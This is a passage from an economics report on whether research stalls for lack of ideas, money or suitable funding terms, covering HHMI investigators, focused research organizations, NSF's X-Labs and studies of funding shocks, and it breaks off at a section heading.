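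The reply is strong, but it supports spending where a neighbouring field is ready to produce discoveries. Molecular biology had been ready since at least 1963, when Weinberg gave it his highest grade and expected it to help with cancer. The panel took that field's success as a sign that a cure was near, although a field can be ready to produce discoveries and still be far from a treatment. A funder with the same budget but no such field to draw on, as in Nelson's example of schooling, would have had fewer promising projects to fund.

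The history also doesn't show how much the extra money sped things up. In 1970, before the law, scientists had already discovered the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy themselves into DNA. Some of the later discoveries would have come without the law, and the same money spread over all of biology might have produced them sooner. The war on cancer was also not a pure test of directed research, because the panel had asked for ample support for fundamental work and the cancer institute kept awarding grants for projects that scientists proposed. Even so, scientists took 11 years to find the first human cancer mutation and 30 to produce Gleevec. A funder who expected a cure by 1976 would have judged the programme a failure and might have stopped funding it just as Bishop and Varmus published.

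### Falling research productivity

People who think ideas are the limit often cite a broader finding, that research in many fields yields less and less for the effort put in. The main source is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The four economists define research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate of the thing being improved ÷ effective number of researchers

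"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, so that a rise in salaries is not counted as a rise in research effort.

Computer chips are Bloom and colleagues' clearest example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers at the main chip and equipment firms grew 18-fold. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by that number, therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on whose research spending is counted. It is 8-fold under a narrower definition of chip research and nearly 350-fold for Intel alone. Bloom and colleagues also found declines for most of the crops, diseases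 and firms they studied.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that steady percentage growth is an odd standard. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did. Needing 18 times as many researchers to achieve that hardly seems a sign of failure. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

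Even on the economists' measure, a programme's productivity can fall without a missing idea holding it back. Chip research never stalled. Each doubling of chip density cost more than the last, but the firms that paid for it achieved it. A manager who cut the budget in 1990 because the figures seemed to show that ideas had run out would have been wrong.

Productivity also falls when researchers work through a good plan. Suppose the known routes to a vaccine are certain to succeed if fully carried out, so that p is 1, and that the first $100 million gives a 50% chance of finishing the work. In the p × e model, the second $100 million raises the chance to 75%, and the third to 87.5%. Each instalment adds half as much to the chance of success as the one before, even though no idea is missing.

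Research can also slow for reasons unrelated to a shortage of ideas in a particular programme. Benjamin Jones found that inventors now first patent at an older age and work in larger teams than they used to, probably because they have more to learn before they reach the edge of their field. Several laboratories may also be duplicating each other's work. A funder could ease some of these problems by paying for training or for different projects.

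In the same study, the estimated fall in the productivity of cancer research depends heavily on how effort is measured. Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved each year by falling death rates among people diagnosed with cancer, and used publications as a measure of research effort. Between 1975 and 2006 the number of cancer publications grew 3.5-fold, and productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2. If only publications on clinical trials are counted, effort grew 14-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 4.8. Both results imply that the yearly gain in life roughly tripled, during decades when critics thought the war on cancer was producing little besides publications. Some of that gain may be an illusion, because earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even if it doesn't delay death.

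These numbers are all averages over a field, and one programme can differ greatly from others in the same field. For breast cancer alone, productivity per publication fell by a factor of 8.2. The measure is least useful for a programme with a single goal it has not reached. The foundation's vaccine and battery programmes would both score close to zero, though only the battery programme seems to lack an idea.

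## The case that the way money is given is the limit

A research programme with good ideas and enough money in total can still stall if the terms of the funding stop researchers from spending it on those ideas. People who hold this third view think most grants are too short, too narrow or too slow to arrive. A standard NIH grant pays one scientist's laboratory for three to five years to carry out a project the scientist described in advance. *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), a paper from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that grants tied to agreed milestones give scientists little reason to attempt anything risky.

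Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, describe how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work, but they thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Capecchi had an idea and money, and the only obstacle was the terms of the grant. But he managed to ignore those terms, and nobody knows how many other scientists ignored similar advice and failed.

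In the p × e model, freedom to spend money on untried ideas may raise p, while paying for the right kind of team raises k, so more of the work gets done with the same money. Raising p and raising k call for nearly opposite reforms, because scientists who are exploring need to be able to drop a plan that isn't working, while twenty engineers building one instrument have to keep to the same plan.

### Howard Hughes investigators

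The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large US charity, chooses biologists to fund and lets them decide what to work on. It usually appoints them for five years and typically renews them at least once. If it decides not to renew them, it keeps paying for two years. At each review, a scientist submits five papers and a short plan. HHMI is lenient at the first review. Among the investigators whom Azoulay and colleagues studied, those with more papers, or more highly cited ones, were no more likely to get a first renewal but clearly more likely to get a second.

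Gustavo Manso had worked out in theory why such terms should encourage exploration. A scientist who tries a new method will probably have worse results at first than one who sticks to a familiar method. If the funder drops people after a poor start, the familiar method is the safer choice, even when the new one would do better over ten years. A funder who wants exploration should therefore tolerate early failure and reward later success.

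To test this, Azoulay and colleagues needed other scientists who were just as good when HHMI made its choice. They had no list of runners-up, so they compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still needed grants, mainly from the NIH. They estimated each person's chance of being appointed by HHMI from their career stage, sex, type of laboratory, NIH funding and highly cited papers. They left out 49 people with no good counterpart in the other group, then gave most weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. A prize winner with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Their preferred estimates compare how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

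Appointment was associated with 39% more papers, and with 97% more papers among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences. The investigators also published about a third more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones. They moved further from their old topics than the prize winners did, and NIH reviewers gave their proposals worse scores. These results fit the idea that HHMI's terms led them to take more risks. For three years after the appointments, though, the two groups published at about the same rate, so a funder who checked then would have seen no benefit.

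HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. Azoulay and colleagues could adjust only for differences they could measure, and the investigators had already been doing unusually well in the years just before HHMI chose them. The economists think the extra failures count against this explanation, since a panel that merely picked rising stars should not have ended up with more failures. They also point out that scientists cannot apply to HHMI, because universities nominate them. But they accept that an expert panel might recognise exploratory scientists before their publications reveal this tendency.

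The investigators' large budgets are at least as much of a problem for a funder who wants to know whether the limit is money or the terms attached to it. The investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, so extra money could explain why they wrote more papers. It less convincingly explains why they changed topics, or why both their best and their worst work became more common.

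Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that the NIH could easily copy the programme, because HHMI takes only exceptional scientists and relies on eminent reviewers whose time is scarce. Changing one term of a grant may not achieve much either. Myers and Tham asked US professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure, and larger grants mostly led people to expand projects they already had. One explanation, reported in Nature, is that changing one grant from one funder hardly affects a scientist's overall incentives.

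### What scientists say they would do

Many scientists say they would work on something else if their funding allowed it. The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu helped set up Fast Grants in 2020 to fund Covid-19 research within days of an application. When they later surveyed the recipients, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without restrictions, according to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Cowen and his colleagues conclude that the grant system keeps some of the world's best scientists from doing the research they think most worthwhile.

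These answers record wishes, and a scientist with a bad idea would want unrestricted money as much as Capecchi did. The recipients were also answering a funder that had just given them money. Some of their other answers may not be typical of scientists generally. For example, 57% said they spend more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, whereas the professors in Bertolotti and colleagues' survey averaged a few hours a week.

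The recipients' accounts of 2020 are more informative. Almost two-thirds said the work would not have happened without the grant. One of them, a team at Yale, developed a widely used saliva test for Covid-19 and could not get money in time from its own school of public health, although the university had an endowment of over $30 billion. Another 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, which matters a great deal in a pandemic. But a delay of a few months cannot explain why a research programme has made little progress in ten years. Slow grants could explain that only if they put people off good projects altogether.

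### Projects that need a team of engineers

More freedom would not help with work that is too big for one laboratory. In the 2010s several researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT tried to start large brain-mapping projects and found no existing institution that suited them (MIT, 2025). One of them, Sam Rodriques, proposed a new kind of organisation in the last chapter of his doctoral thesis. A year later, in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) urged the next US administration to create such organisations. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit team with a fixed lifespan and budget, built to deliver one tool, dataset or method that a field lacks. In 2021 Adam Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official, founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that helps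 scientists set up FROs and find donors for them.

The argument for FROs is that projects often go untouched when they suit neither academic nor commercial incentives (Wu 2023, *Focused Research Organizations*). Doctoral students and young researchers do most of the work in a university laboratory, and they need papers under their own names to get their next job. A tool that takes 15 people five years to build produces few such papers, and much of the work, such as testing software or making a chemical process reliable, produces none. Universities also struggle to match industry pay for engineers. A company could hire the engineers, but its investors would want a product to sell, and a free dataset brings in no revenue.

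In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick acknowledge that research institutes and government laboratories build tools for other scientists. They argue only that such places are slow to put together a new team when somebody identifies a new gap. In their view, a suitable project needs 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years, and must produce something that lets other researchers do important new experiments.

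In its guide for applicants, *Get involved*, Convergent Research turns away people who want to do what their laboratory already does "but with more money". It also rejects start-ups looking for charitable funding, and plans to put 20 excellent researchers in a building to follow their own interests. It discourages attempts to solve a field's biggest intellectual problem directly, preferring tools that would help others to solve it. Convergent therefore tries to exclude both projects that lack only money and projects that lack an idea. The vaccine programme from the start of this report would not qualify, because existing organisations can run its trials. The battery programme would qualify only if somebody could name an instrument or dataset that would narrow the search for a new material, and knew how to build it.

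Marblestone and Gamick estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 suitable gaps. At $20 million to $50 million each, filling them all would cost $2 billion to $10 billion, less than a quarter of the NIH's annual spending. If they are right, this shortage is cheap to fix and accounts for only some of science's stalled programmes.

### How a FRO starts, runs and closes

Convergent looks for projects by holding workshops, commissioning papers on what a field lacks, and inviting proposals a few pages long. Its staff ask experts about the promising projects and then look for a donor, since Convergent does not pay for FROs itself. It helps the founders write a full technical proposal only once a donor is interested. Outside experts then review this proposal, which includes milestones and a plan for getting the results to users.

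A good project that no donor likes will therefore never start. Artemis was a proposed $35 million FRO that would have developed alternatives to mice for medical research. Its founder, alexaraki, gave up in December 2025 after about a year and a half without finding a funder. In *What I did wrong with Artemis*, alexaraki estimates that fewer than ten people in the world have both the money and the interest to back such a specific project. But experienced advisers had suggested that Artemis was tackling the wrong problem or proposing the wrong solution, and the founder is not sure whether it failed because there were too few donors or because the idea was weak.

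Once a FRO has its money, its staff work on it full-time. Convergent has recruited well from universities and industry, although large technology companies can outbid it for some specialists. Marblestone and Gamick had more trouble with milestones. At first they copied the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which writes numerical targets into its contracts years ahead, but they found that nobody could forecast the right targets that early. FROs now keep one fixed long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also set points at which the team checks whether the basic premise still holds and may stop if it doesn't. Even these supporters of tightly planned research loosened their plans, for much the same reason that critics dislike the milestones in ordinary grants.

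A FRO is supposed to close or become something else when its term ends. It might hand its tool to a permanent foundation or government programme, or turn into a company. Some early FROs have become ordinary non-profits, and Forest Neurotech, which works on brain implants, has moved into a company called Merge Labs. alexaraki calls this "incredible" but says it is still unclear how every FRO is meant to end. When a FRO becomes a company, its donors may wonder whether investors would have paid for the work from the start.

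### What FROs have delivered

Convergent had launched ten FROs by the end of 2025. According to Convergent Research's *About us*, it has raised almost $400 million for them from more than 30 donors, an average of up to about $40 million per FRO. The table lists what six of the FROs have produced and the larger progress they hope other researchers will make as a result.

| FRO | Delivered so far | Progress it is meant to enable |
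|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio (2021) | A brain-mapping method and a map of part of a mouse hippocampus | Affordable wiring maps of whole mammalian brains |
| Cultivarium (2021) | Software that predicts from a microbe's genome how to grow it | Use of many more species in biology and industry |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Methods for measuring proteins in many more samples at once | Protein studies on the scale of DNA studies |
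| Lean FRO | New versions of software that checks mathematical proofs | Reliable and partly automated mathematics |
| [C]Worthy | A global atlas of where adding alkaline material to the sea best removes carbon dioxide | Trustworthy measurement of carbon removal |
| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound brain devices, now in human studies | Brain–computer interfaces that need less surgery |

E11 Bio wants to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. The work is slow because software makes mistakes when it follows each nerve cell's thin branches through a tangle of others, and people have to correct them. E11's PRISM method marks cells with different combinations of proteins so that software can tell neighbours apart. E11 first showed it in 2024, three years after the FRO started, and has used it on part of one region of a mouse brain. This is a real result, but E11 has not yet achieved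 a hundredfold saving on a whole brain. Even a complete map might leave neuroscientists short of ideas. They have had a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 nerve cells since 1986 and still cannot fully predict the worm's behaviour from it.

The most impressive number comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of the proteins in cells. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from December 2025, Marblestone says that FROs have improved its "cost-performance" 27-fold. He and Gamick describe what is probably the same advance as a nearly 30-fold increase in how many samples researchers can analyse in parallel. Such an increase doesn't necessarily reduce costs by the same factor. If machine time made up 80% of the cost of a sample and preparation the other 20%, running 27 samples at once would make each one only about 4.4 times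 cheaper. Either way, the improvement is large and is the sort of technical result that a FRO exists to produce. Whether it speeds up research on any disease depends on how many laboratories adopt it and whether they know which proteins to look for.

Lean is the case where progress in the field is easiest to see. It is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. In 2024 Google DeepMind used it to build an AI system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Marblestone says that companies now worth over $1 billion have grown up partly because of such tools. But Leonardo de Moura began writing Lean at Microsoft in 2013, ten years before the FRO took over its development, and volunteers had already translated a lot of mathematics into it. Much of the later progress also came from better AI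 models. The FRO gave a popular tool a full-time team of engineers, which neither mathematics departments nor volunteers were likely to provide. That was probably a good use of money, but it accounts for much less than all of the progress in automated mathematics since then.

Marblestone told MIT that the first tools are concrete evidence that FROs work, "because no other entity could have released these tools". He also thinks people should judge FROs over about ten years, which means around 2031 for the first ones, and should count the companies and larger projects that grow out of them as well as their tools. In the same interview, Rodriques called the model "still an experiment".

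### Governments try the model

Governments are already trying new ways of giving money, before it is clear whether they work. In December 2025 the NSF announced a programme called Tech Labs, for independent teams outside universities and companies. Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, reports that the agency planned awards of $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. The smallest award would therefore total at least $40 million, compared with $20 million to $50 million for an entire FRO. In May 2026 NSF renamed the programme X-Labs and committed $1.5 billion to it over ten years, enough for 7 to 37 four-year awards of the planned size. On 7 December 2026 it named the first seven teams, all working on scientific instruments. One of them, Theia Labs, comes from Convergent and aims to map proteins and sugars inside tissue, molecule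 by molecule.

X-Labs differ somewhat from FROs. NSF wants its teams to develop technology until private investors are ready to take over. The Scientist reported that officials have talked about crossing the "valley of death" between a laboratory prototype and a product. Rodriques wants government money to go to tools that help a whole field, even if nobody could sell them, because companies already do the rest. If NSF picks teams for their commercial prospects, it may pay for projects that had other sources of money. The timing has also made some scientists uneasy about new programmes of this kind. NSF launched X-Labs while its core budget faced a proposed cut of 55%, according to Buntz (2026), in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’*. A new way of giving money can do little for science if it replaces a larger amount given in the old way.

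In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of risky research, asked Convergent to help it create at least one FRO. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five won places on a six-month residency, with plans ranging from sharing environmental data to computer hardware for governing AI. Two FROs, Meridial and Echo Labs, launched in April 2026 with a combined £21 million, according to BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026). Each received less than Convergent's usual minimum of $20 million.

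The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) describes a project led by Gemma Milne that will use interviews and documents to study how this first group of British FROs takes shape and which British rules hinder it. The project should be useful to anyone who wants to start a FRO in Britain. But Milne is working with Convergent's British arm, and the plan mentions no comparison with similar projects that got ordinary grants, so the project is unlikely to settle whether FROs get more done with the same money.

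### What a FRO's success or failure would prove

A FRO can start only once somebody knows roughly what to build and how, so if it succeeds, the field evidently did not lack that idea. It may have lacked the right organisation, or just $40 million. In the p × e model, the chance of finishing the work depends on k multiplied by F, so doubling k has the same effect as doubling the money. At the 2007 average of $225,000 a year, not counting universities' overheads, $40 million would have paid for about 44 four-year NIH grants. The case for the third view depends on what those 44 laboratories would have done with the money. The answer seems fairly clear for Lean, because dozens of separate laboratories would be a poor way to maintain one piece of software. It is less clear for a new method of measuring proteins, because university laboratories have often invented such methods.

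The lack of a tool may also turn out not to be what was holding a field back. Scientists could get cheap protein measurements and still not understand the disease they are studying. But a good tool can also help people find an idea that nobody had planned for. Marblestone and Gamick point out that the cost of reading a million letters of DNA has fallen from over $5,000 to less than a cent in about 20 years, and that scientists now use cheap sequencing in ways its developers never expected, such as identifying species from traces in air and water. A funder facing a missing idea might therefore still back a FRO, in the hope that its tool will raise p for everybody else. Building the tool would not show that this had happened, because it depends on discoveries nobody can foresee.

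A FRO's failure could reveal more than its success, provided the team did its job well. Suppose experts give its technical plan an 80% chance of being sound. If a team with a 95% chance of carrying out a sound plan fails, that estimate drops to 17%. If inexperience and a shortage of money had cut the team's chance to 60%, the estimate drops only to 62%. Failure in an ordinary stalled field is rarely as informative, because dozens of laboratories have each tried part of the plan. A FRO that tests its riskiest assumption in the first year and publishes the result could tell a funder a lot for a few million dollars.

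So far there is little evidence about FROs that failed. Marblestone and Gamick write openly about bad milestones, inexperienced managers and changes of leadership, but they do not name any FRO that failed or explain what its failure taught them. Artemis never got far enough to test its science. Most published accounts of FROs come from people who run them, fund them or hope to start one. The ten that Convergent launched had already been approved by its experts and attracted a donor, so a high success rate among them would partly reflect that selection, as with HHMI's investigators.

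Funders could collect better evidence fairly easily. Caleb Watney, whose think tank proposed the X-Labs model, told Zhang that it is not a true experiment "unless there's some way for the thing to fail", and that NSF seemed willing to gather data on whether X-Labs do better than ordinary grants. NSF plans to drop some teams after a nine-month first phase, and it could follow those as closely as the ones it keeps, though with seven teams the comparison would be rough. ARIA and Convergent could follow a larger group, the 90 or so applicants they turned down. If universities or companies build many of the tools those applicants proposed in the next few years anyway, Marblestone's claim that nobody else could do such work will look doubtful. The claim will look much stronger if almost none of the tools get built and outside experts still think the plans were sound.

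## Whether more money produces more science: evidence from funding shocks

Scientists who win grants publish more than scientists who don't, but the difference overstates the effect of the grants, because panels tend to choose people who already publish a lot. Suppose that over five years the winners would have written 12 papers each without a grant and the losers 8, and a grant adds one paper. A funder who compares the two groups sees 13 papers against 8 and credits the grant with five papers instead of one. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones overstates the effect of money in the same way if governments favour promising fields.

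Poor records bias the estimate in the other direction. Universities make errors in reporting their research spending, and an increase that exists only in the accounts produces no papers. The more such increases the data contain, the smaller the effect of money appears.

A funding shock helps with both problems because neither promising research nor poor bookkeeping causes it. *Public Research Funding and Scientific Productivity* (Sattari and Weinberg, 2018) uses changes in the budgets of the NIH's 27 institutes and centres, which rise and fall at different times for political reasons. It covers 137,499 investigators supported by the NIH over 31 years and ties each one to the institute they started with, so that later moves toward better-funded subjects don't distort the comparison.

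### Proposals that just missed a grant

The simplest design, which economists call a regression discontinuity, compares proposals that scored just either side of a funding cut-off. If the NIH narrowly funds one proposal and narrowly rejects another, the two are probably about equally good, so any later difference between the two scientists is probably due to the grant.

In a 2011 paper, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied grant proposals that scientists sent to the NIH between 1980 and 2000. They found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one more paper over the next five years, a 7% increase. A typical applicant would therefore have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

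The main weakness is that losing applicants rarely go without money. They can apply again or turn to a charity, a company or their own university, so the comparison is between scientists with this grant and scientists with whatever other funding they found. Jacob and Lefgren thought this was a likely reason for the small effect.

The cut-off is also less strict than the design needs. At many agencies, programme staff can pass over a well-scored proposal and fund a lower-scored one. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH fellowship, concludes that this makes regression discontinuity unsuitable for many systems of science funding. Jacob and Lefgren reduced the problem by treating the cut-off as raising the chance of a grant rather than deciding it. But the comparison is still less reliable when staff fund the most promising near misses, and nobody outside the agency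 can see exactly how they choose.

### Football results

American universities with successful football teams earn a great deal from tickets, broadcasting and donations from former students. Texas A&M University raised more on the night its quarterback won the sport's main individual prize than it usually does in a month. Some of this money goes to laboratories, so Tabakovic and Wollmann (2019), in *The impact of money on science*, used unexpectedly good seasons as funding shocks.

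Tabakovic and Wollmann measured surprise with a poll in which sports journalists rank the best college football teams. The votes before the season show what experts expected, and the change by the end shows how far the team beat or missed those expectations. A university's research is very unlikely to affect these surprises. The study followed the 40 universities with the largest swings in votes over 27 years. When a team beat expectations by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary swing, the university's own spending on research rose by 2.4% the next year as a result, or by about $1.9 million at the average university in the sample. Football results did not change federal grants, professors' salaries or spending on buildings, so the extra money went on things like laboratory materials, software and research staff.

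For every 1% rise in a university's own research money, its scientists published between 0.13% and 0.28% more papers. At the top of that range, an unexpectedly good football season leads to about 0.7% more papers. When the football results are left out of the analysis, the same data show only about 0.05% more papers for each 1% rise in money, which suggests that errors in the accounts hide much of the effect of money.

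The range comes from four ways of counting papers. Only the highest figure, for papers in basic science, is statistically significant at the 5% level. Tabakovic and Wollmann also counted papers from the calendar year after the spending, which is soon for research to appear in print. Counting so early favours projects that were nearly finished and had run out of money, and administrators told the two economists that spare funds often go to such projects. A university that gives its windfall to stalled but promising work will get a good return even if most of its other research would not benefit from more money.

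The effect on patents was stronger, with a 1% rise in research money leading to about 1.2% more patent applications. Universities' income from licensing inventions to companies also rose, by between 15 and 35 cents for each extra dollar, so companies were willing to pay for some of what the money produced.

### Windfalls and company patents

Studies of individual scientists or universities miss what other people do with the results. Azoulay and colleagues therefore examined how NIH funding affects patenting by drug and biotechnology companies.

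They divided NIH research into areas, each defined by a disease, a branch of science and a year, such as cancer research reviewed by a panel on cell signalling in 1995. The 14,085 areas received about $41 million each on average. For each institute, they looked at the 25 proposals on either side of the funding cut-off. If luck decides which of these win, about half of each area's proposals in that window should win on average. If an area has ten proposals near the cut-off and seven win, it has two more grants than expected, a windfall of $3.2 million at the average of $1.6 million per grant. Areas with a windfall in one year were no more likely to get extra money in the year before or after, which is consistent with the windfalls being luck.

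Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect by counting company patents that drew on research similar to the area's own, whether or not the NIH had funded that research. Including research the NIH had not funded matters because public money might only replace work that companies would have done themselves, in which case the total number of patents would not rise.

In the published version of the study, another $10 million in funding led to 2.7 more patents, slightly above the 2.3 in the working paper. For the average area, that is a 25% increase in funding and an 11% increase in patents, which gives an elasticity of 0.44. But the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with anything from about zero to five more patents. Most patents also never lead to a treatment. For drugs that reached late-stage trials or approval, the estimate is one more patent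 for about every $128 million.

A windfall can only pay for proposals that scientists have already written, so the design measures the effect of funding proposals further down the existing list. People who think money is the limit want funders to do something close to this. The design cannot measure what happens when a large, announced increase draws new people into a field.

### Sudden cuts

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied researchers whose funding suddenly fell. The US government pays for research through hundreds of programmes with narrow subjects, such as cardiovascular disease. Babina and her colleagues found 61 whose funding dropped by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. Typically, an agency had taken money from these programmes to spend more on another. Since the funding came back, officials probably hadn't decided these fields were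 finished.

They then followed about 1,300 people at 22 universities who had relied on one of these programmes for more than half of their funding, and compared them with 16,700 who relied on programmes without such a drop. The programmes recovered within three years, but the researchers' federal funding did not, and was 28% lower on average after the cut. Their total funding fell by only 14%, because some found companies to pay for their work.

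After the cuts, researchers published 15% fewer papers overall and 26% fewer in basic science. Most of the overall loss was in highly cited papers and leading journals. Researchers also became about 80% less likely to start or join a newly founded technology company, but roughly twice as likely to be named as an inventor on a patent. Babina and colleagues attribute this to the terms of company funding. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish their results or build a business on them, while a company's contract often gives the company the rights. Of the patents owned by companies, over 40% came from research the owner had funded. The additional patents were cited less than usual.

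The effects were larger for people whose grants were at least two years old and who would soon need new ones. They lost 39% of their federal funding, compared with 20% for those with recent grants. We would expect this pattern if the cut caused the effects. Companies in the same industries, which depend little on federal research grants, kept patenting and starting up at the same rate, so these subjects had not run out of opportunities.

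Because such start-ups are rare, the 80% fall amounts to only about two fewer a year among 1,300 people. The estimated fall in papers covers only biomedical papers, and it stops being statistically significant once the calculation allows for researchers in the same programme or department having good and bad years together. The losses in basic and highly cited papers remain significant after this adjustment.

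### Putting the estimates on one scale

These results can be compared by elasticity or by the cost of one more paper or patent. The average university in the football study published 1,158 scientific papers a year, including applied science, and spent $78.2 million of its own money on research. With an elasticity of 0.127, the unrounded figure for those papers, another $1 million buys 0.127 × 1,158 ÷ 78.2 = 1.9 papers, or about $530,000 per paper. The same calculation for basic science, with 658 papers and an elasticity of 0.28, gives about $420,000 per paper.

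| Study | What changed | Output | Elasticity | Cost of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Lefgren | Winning an NIH grant | Papers | 0.1, if winning doubles a laboratory's funds | $1.7 million |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | A university's own research money | Papers | 0.13 to 0.28 | $0.4 to $0.5 million |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | A university's own research money | The university's patent applications | 1.2 | $2.6 million |
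| Azoulay and colleagues | NIH money for a research area | Companies' patents | 0.44 | $3.7 million |
| Babina and colleagues | A sudden fall in a federal programme | Biomedical papers | 0.55 for federal money, 1.1 for all money | Not comparable |

Even the elasticities need care to compare, because they refer to different sources of funding. Universities in the football study funded less than a quarter of their research themselves, so a 1% rise in their own funding raised their total research funding by only 0.235%. If a dollar has the same effect whatever its source, the elasticity with respect to total research funding is between about 0.5 (0.127 ÷ 0.235) and 1.2 (0.28 ÷ 0.235). That range includes both of Babina and colleagues' figures.

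Jacob and Lefgren's result looks much smaller, with one paper costing three to four times as much as in the football study. Money that losing applicants found elsewhere could explain a good part of the difference. If a paper costs half a million dollars, one more paper means that winners ended up with only about $500,000 more than losers. The losers would then have had to replace $1.2 million of the $1.7 million, or about 70%. Babina and colleagues measured something similar directly. Federal grants made up about 80% of their researchers' funding, so losing 28% of them should have reduced the total by 22%. It fell by 14%, so researchers replaced a little over a third of what they lost. If NIH applicants did no better, replacement explains only some of the gap. Some of the rest may come from universities choosing projects that needed only a little more money to finish.

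*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, notes that economists in this field also disagree about whether to follow individual scientists or whole institutions or fields. The choice can greatly change the measured effect of funding. Azoulay and colleagues found that more than half of the patents resulting from extra money for one disease were mainly about other diseases. A study that followed only the scientists who received the money would miss these patents. But following individuals can also overstate the benefit of grants. If a winner hires a talented young researcher who would otherwise have joined a rival, the winner's laboratory publishes more papers but the rival's publishes fewer, so the field gains little.

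The choice of output matters most for patents. Babina and colleagues found that university scientists file more patents when federal money is cut, so a funder who judged research by that count would conclude that cuts improve it. Azoulay and colleagues found that federal money produces more patents, but they counted patents filed by companies that use the research. Both findings can be right, because researchers who lose public money do more patentable work for their next funder, and over time other companies have less open science to draw on.

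The evidence is fairly strong that research money produces papers and useful inventions on average. An elasticity between 0.1 and 0.6 would fit most of it, and Bertolotti and colleagues inferred a similar range from professors' answers about hypothetical funding. Using that range to predict the effect of doubling a budget is an extrapolation, because the funding changes that followed football seasons were all smaller than that.

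### The American cuts of 2025

In 2025 US agencies began to cancel research grants in large numbers. By January 2026 the NSF alone had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996. These cancellations are a poor test of how funding affects research, although it helps that officials did not choose the grants for their lack of scientific promise. Officials screened many of them for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis", so the cancellations both took money away from certain subjects and discouraged other researchers from working on them. A later fall in papers on those subjects could have either cause.

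Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, looked for the effect of the warning in 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists usually release working papers before journals review them, so changes show up quickly. The study compared American universities that get an above-average share of their research money from the federal government with those that rely on it less. After the list of flagged words became public, the share of papers that used those words when writing about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others.

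About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about one of these subjects, so economists were not just changing the wording. The fall also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal money, which is why Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship is a better explanation than cancelled grants. The effect is smaller and could be due to chance when they classify economists by their own university instead of by where most of the co-authors work.

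The total number of papers from the more dependent universities did not fall relative to the others. This is only weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because economists need little equipment and many of the papers they released by June 2026 must have been under way before the cuts. Overall American output did fall relative to British output, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

Laboratory science will take longer to show any effect. In the federal programmes that Babina and colleagues studied, the number of papers began to fall only in the second or third year after a cut. If the same happens this time, the losses will start to appear in 2027 or 2028. Anyone measuring them will also have to account for grants that courts restored and for universities that used their own money to keep laboratories open.

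The NIH's switch to paying for more grants in full at the start may be a better experiment. It left less money for new grants in 2025, so many scientists missed out with scores that would have won them a grant a year earlier. Their proposals were no worse than those funded in 2024, and most were not about forbidden subjects. An economist could compare their work over the next five years with that of scientists who won grants with the same scores in 2024.

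In July 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that cutting the NIH's funding of outside preclinical research by 10% would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5%, or roughly two a year. The full effect would take decades because drugs take so long to develop. The windfall study's elasticity of 0.44 gives the same result, since 0.9 to the power 0.44 is 0.955, so the CBO's forecast should probably not count as separate evidence. With the same elasticity, an NIH that was 40% smaller would have led to about 20% fewer drugs, which lies between the 11.7% and 51.4% that the earlier study of such a cut found by counting patent citations.

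### More papers without more progress

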